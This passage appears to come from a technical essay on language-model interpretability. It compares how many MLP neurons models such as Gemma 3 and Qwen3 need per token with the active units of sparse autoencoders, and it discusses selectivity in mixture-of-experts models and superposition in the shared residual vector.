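| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose. The largest model, which has 62 layers, needed an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token, whereas Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders had 80 to 320 active units. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because an autoencoder usually replaces the activity at a single layer and may damage the predictions more, but they suggest that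 neurons describe ordinary text much less sparsely than autoencoder units do.

inneratom-ai also found that the figure of 92.2% depends on which neurons one counts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because each expert received only certain kinds of token. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with k-means instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where a token's identity has much less influence on the choice of expert.

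The growing numbers are consistent with Cammarata's estimate, because a model that recognised more attributes in each token would use more neurons even if every neuron had exactly one function. They are also consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons, because choosing between "is" and "are" requires far less than predicting every word of an arbitrary text. The numbers matter most to anyone who hopes to understand a complete prediction by reading the descriptions of the neurons involved.

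Another objection concerns the texts on which researchers test neurons. BERT's neurons showed different patterns in different collections of text, so a description that works well on ordinary text could fail on unusual prompts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability research was supposed to explain problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the companies knows whether the Goodfire results hold for closed models with unpublished designs, but considers some transfer likely.

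### Where an autoencoder could still be needed

Unlike autoencoder units, neurons need no additional training, leave no reconstruction error, and do not change with an autoencoder's random seed. Researchers who propose a new autoencoder design should therefore show that it improves on neurons, as Arora and colleagues recommend.

But even if every neuron had a single function, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, and all 458,752 neurons add their vectors to the same activity vector of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 of these vectors can be at right angles to each other, so even single-function neurons would have to make overlapping contributions unless most of them were redundant. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) distinguishes the two ideas by describing the opposite case, in which polysemantic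 neurons arise without superposition.

Many of the autoencoders for language models, including those of Heap and colleagues and of Korznikov and colleagues, were trained on this shared vector. Its individual numbers are not MLP neurons, and the model does not apply a separate cutoff to each of them, so the vector has no existing set of neurons to interpret. A researcher can trace which MLP neurons contributed to it, but it also contains the original token and the output of the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The evidence for interpretable neurons is therefore a stronger argument against training autoencoders on activity inside an MLP than against training them on the shared vector.
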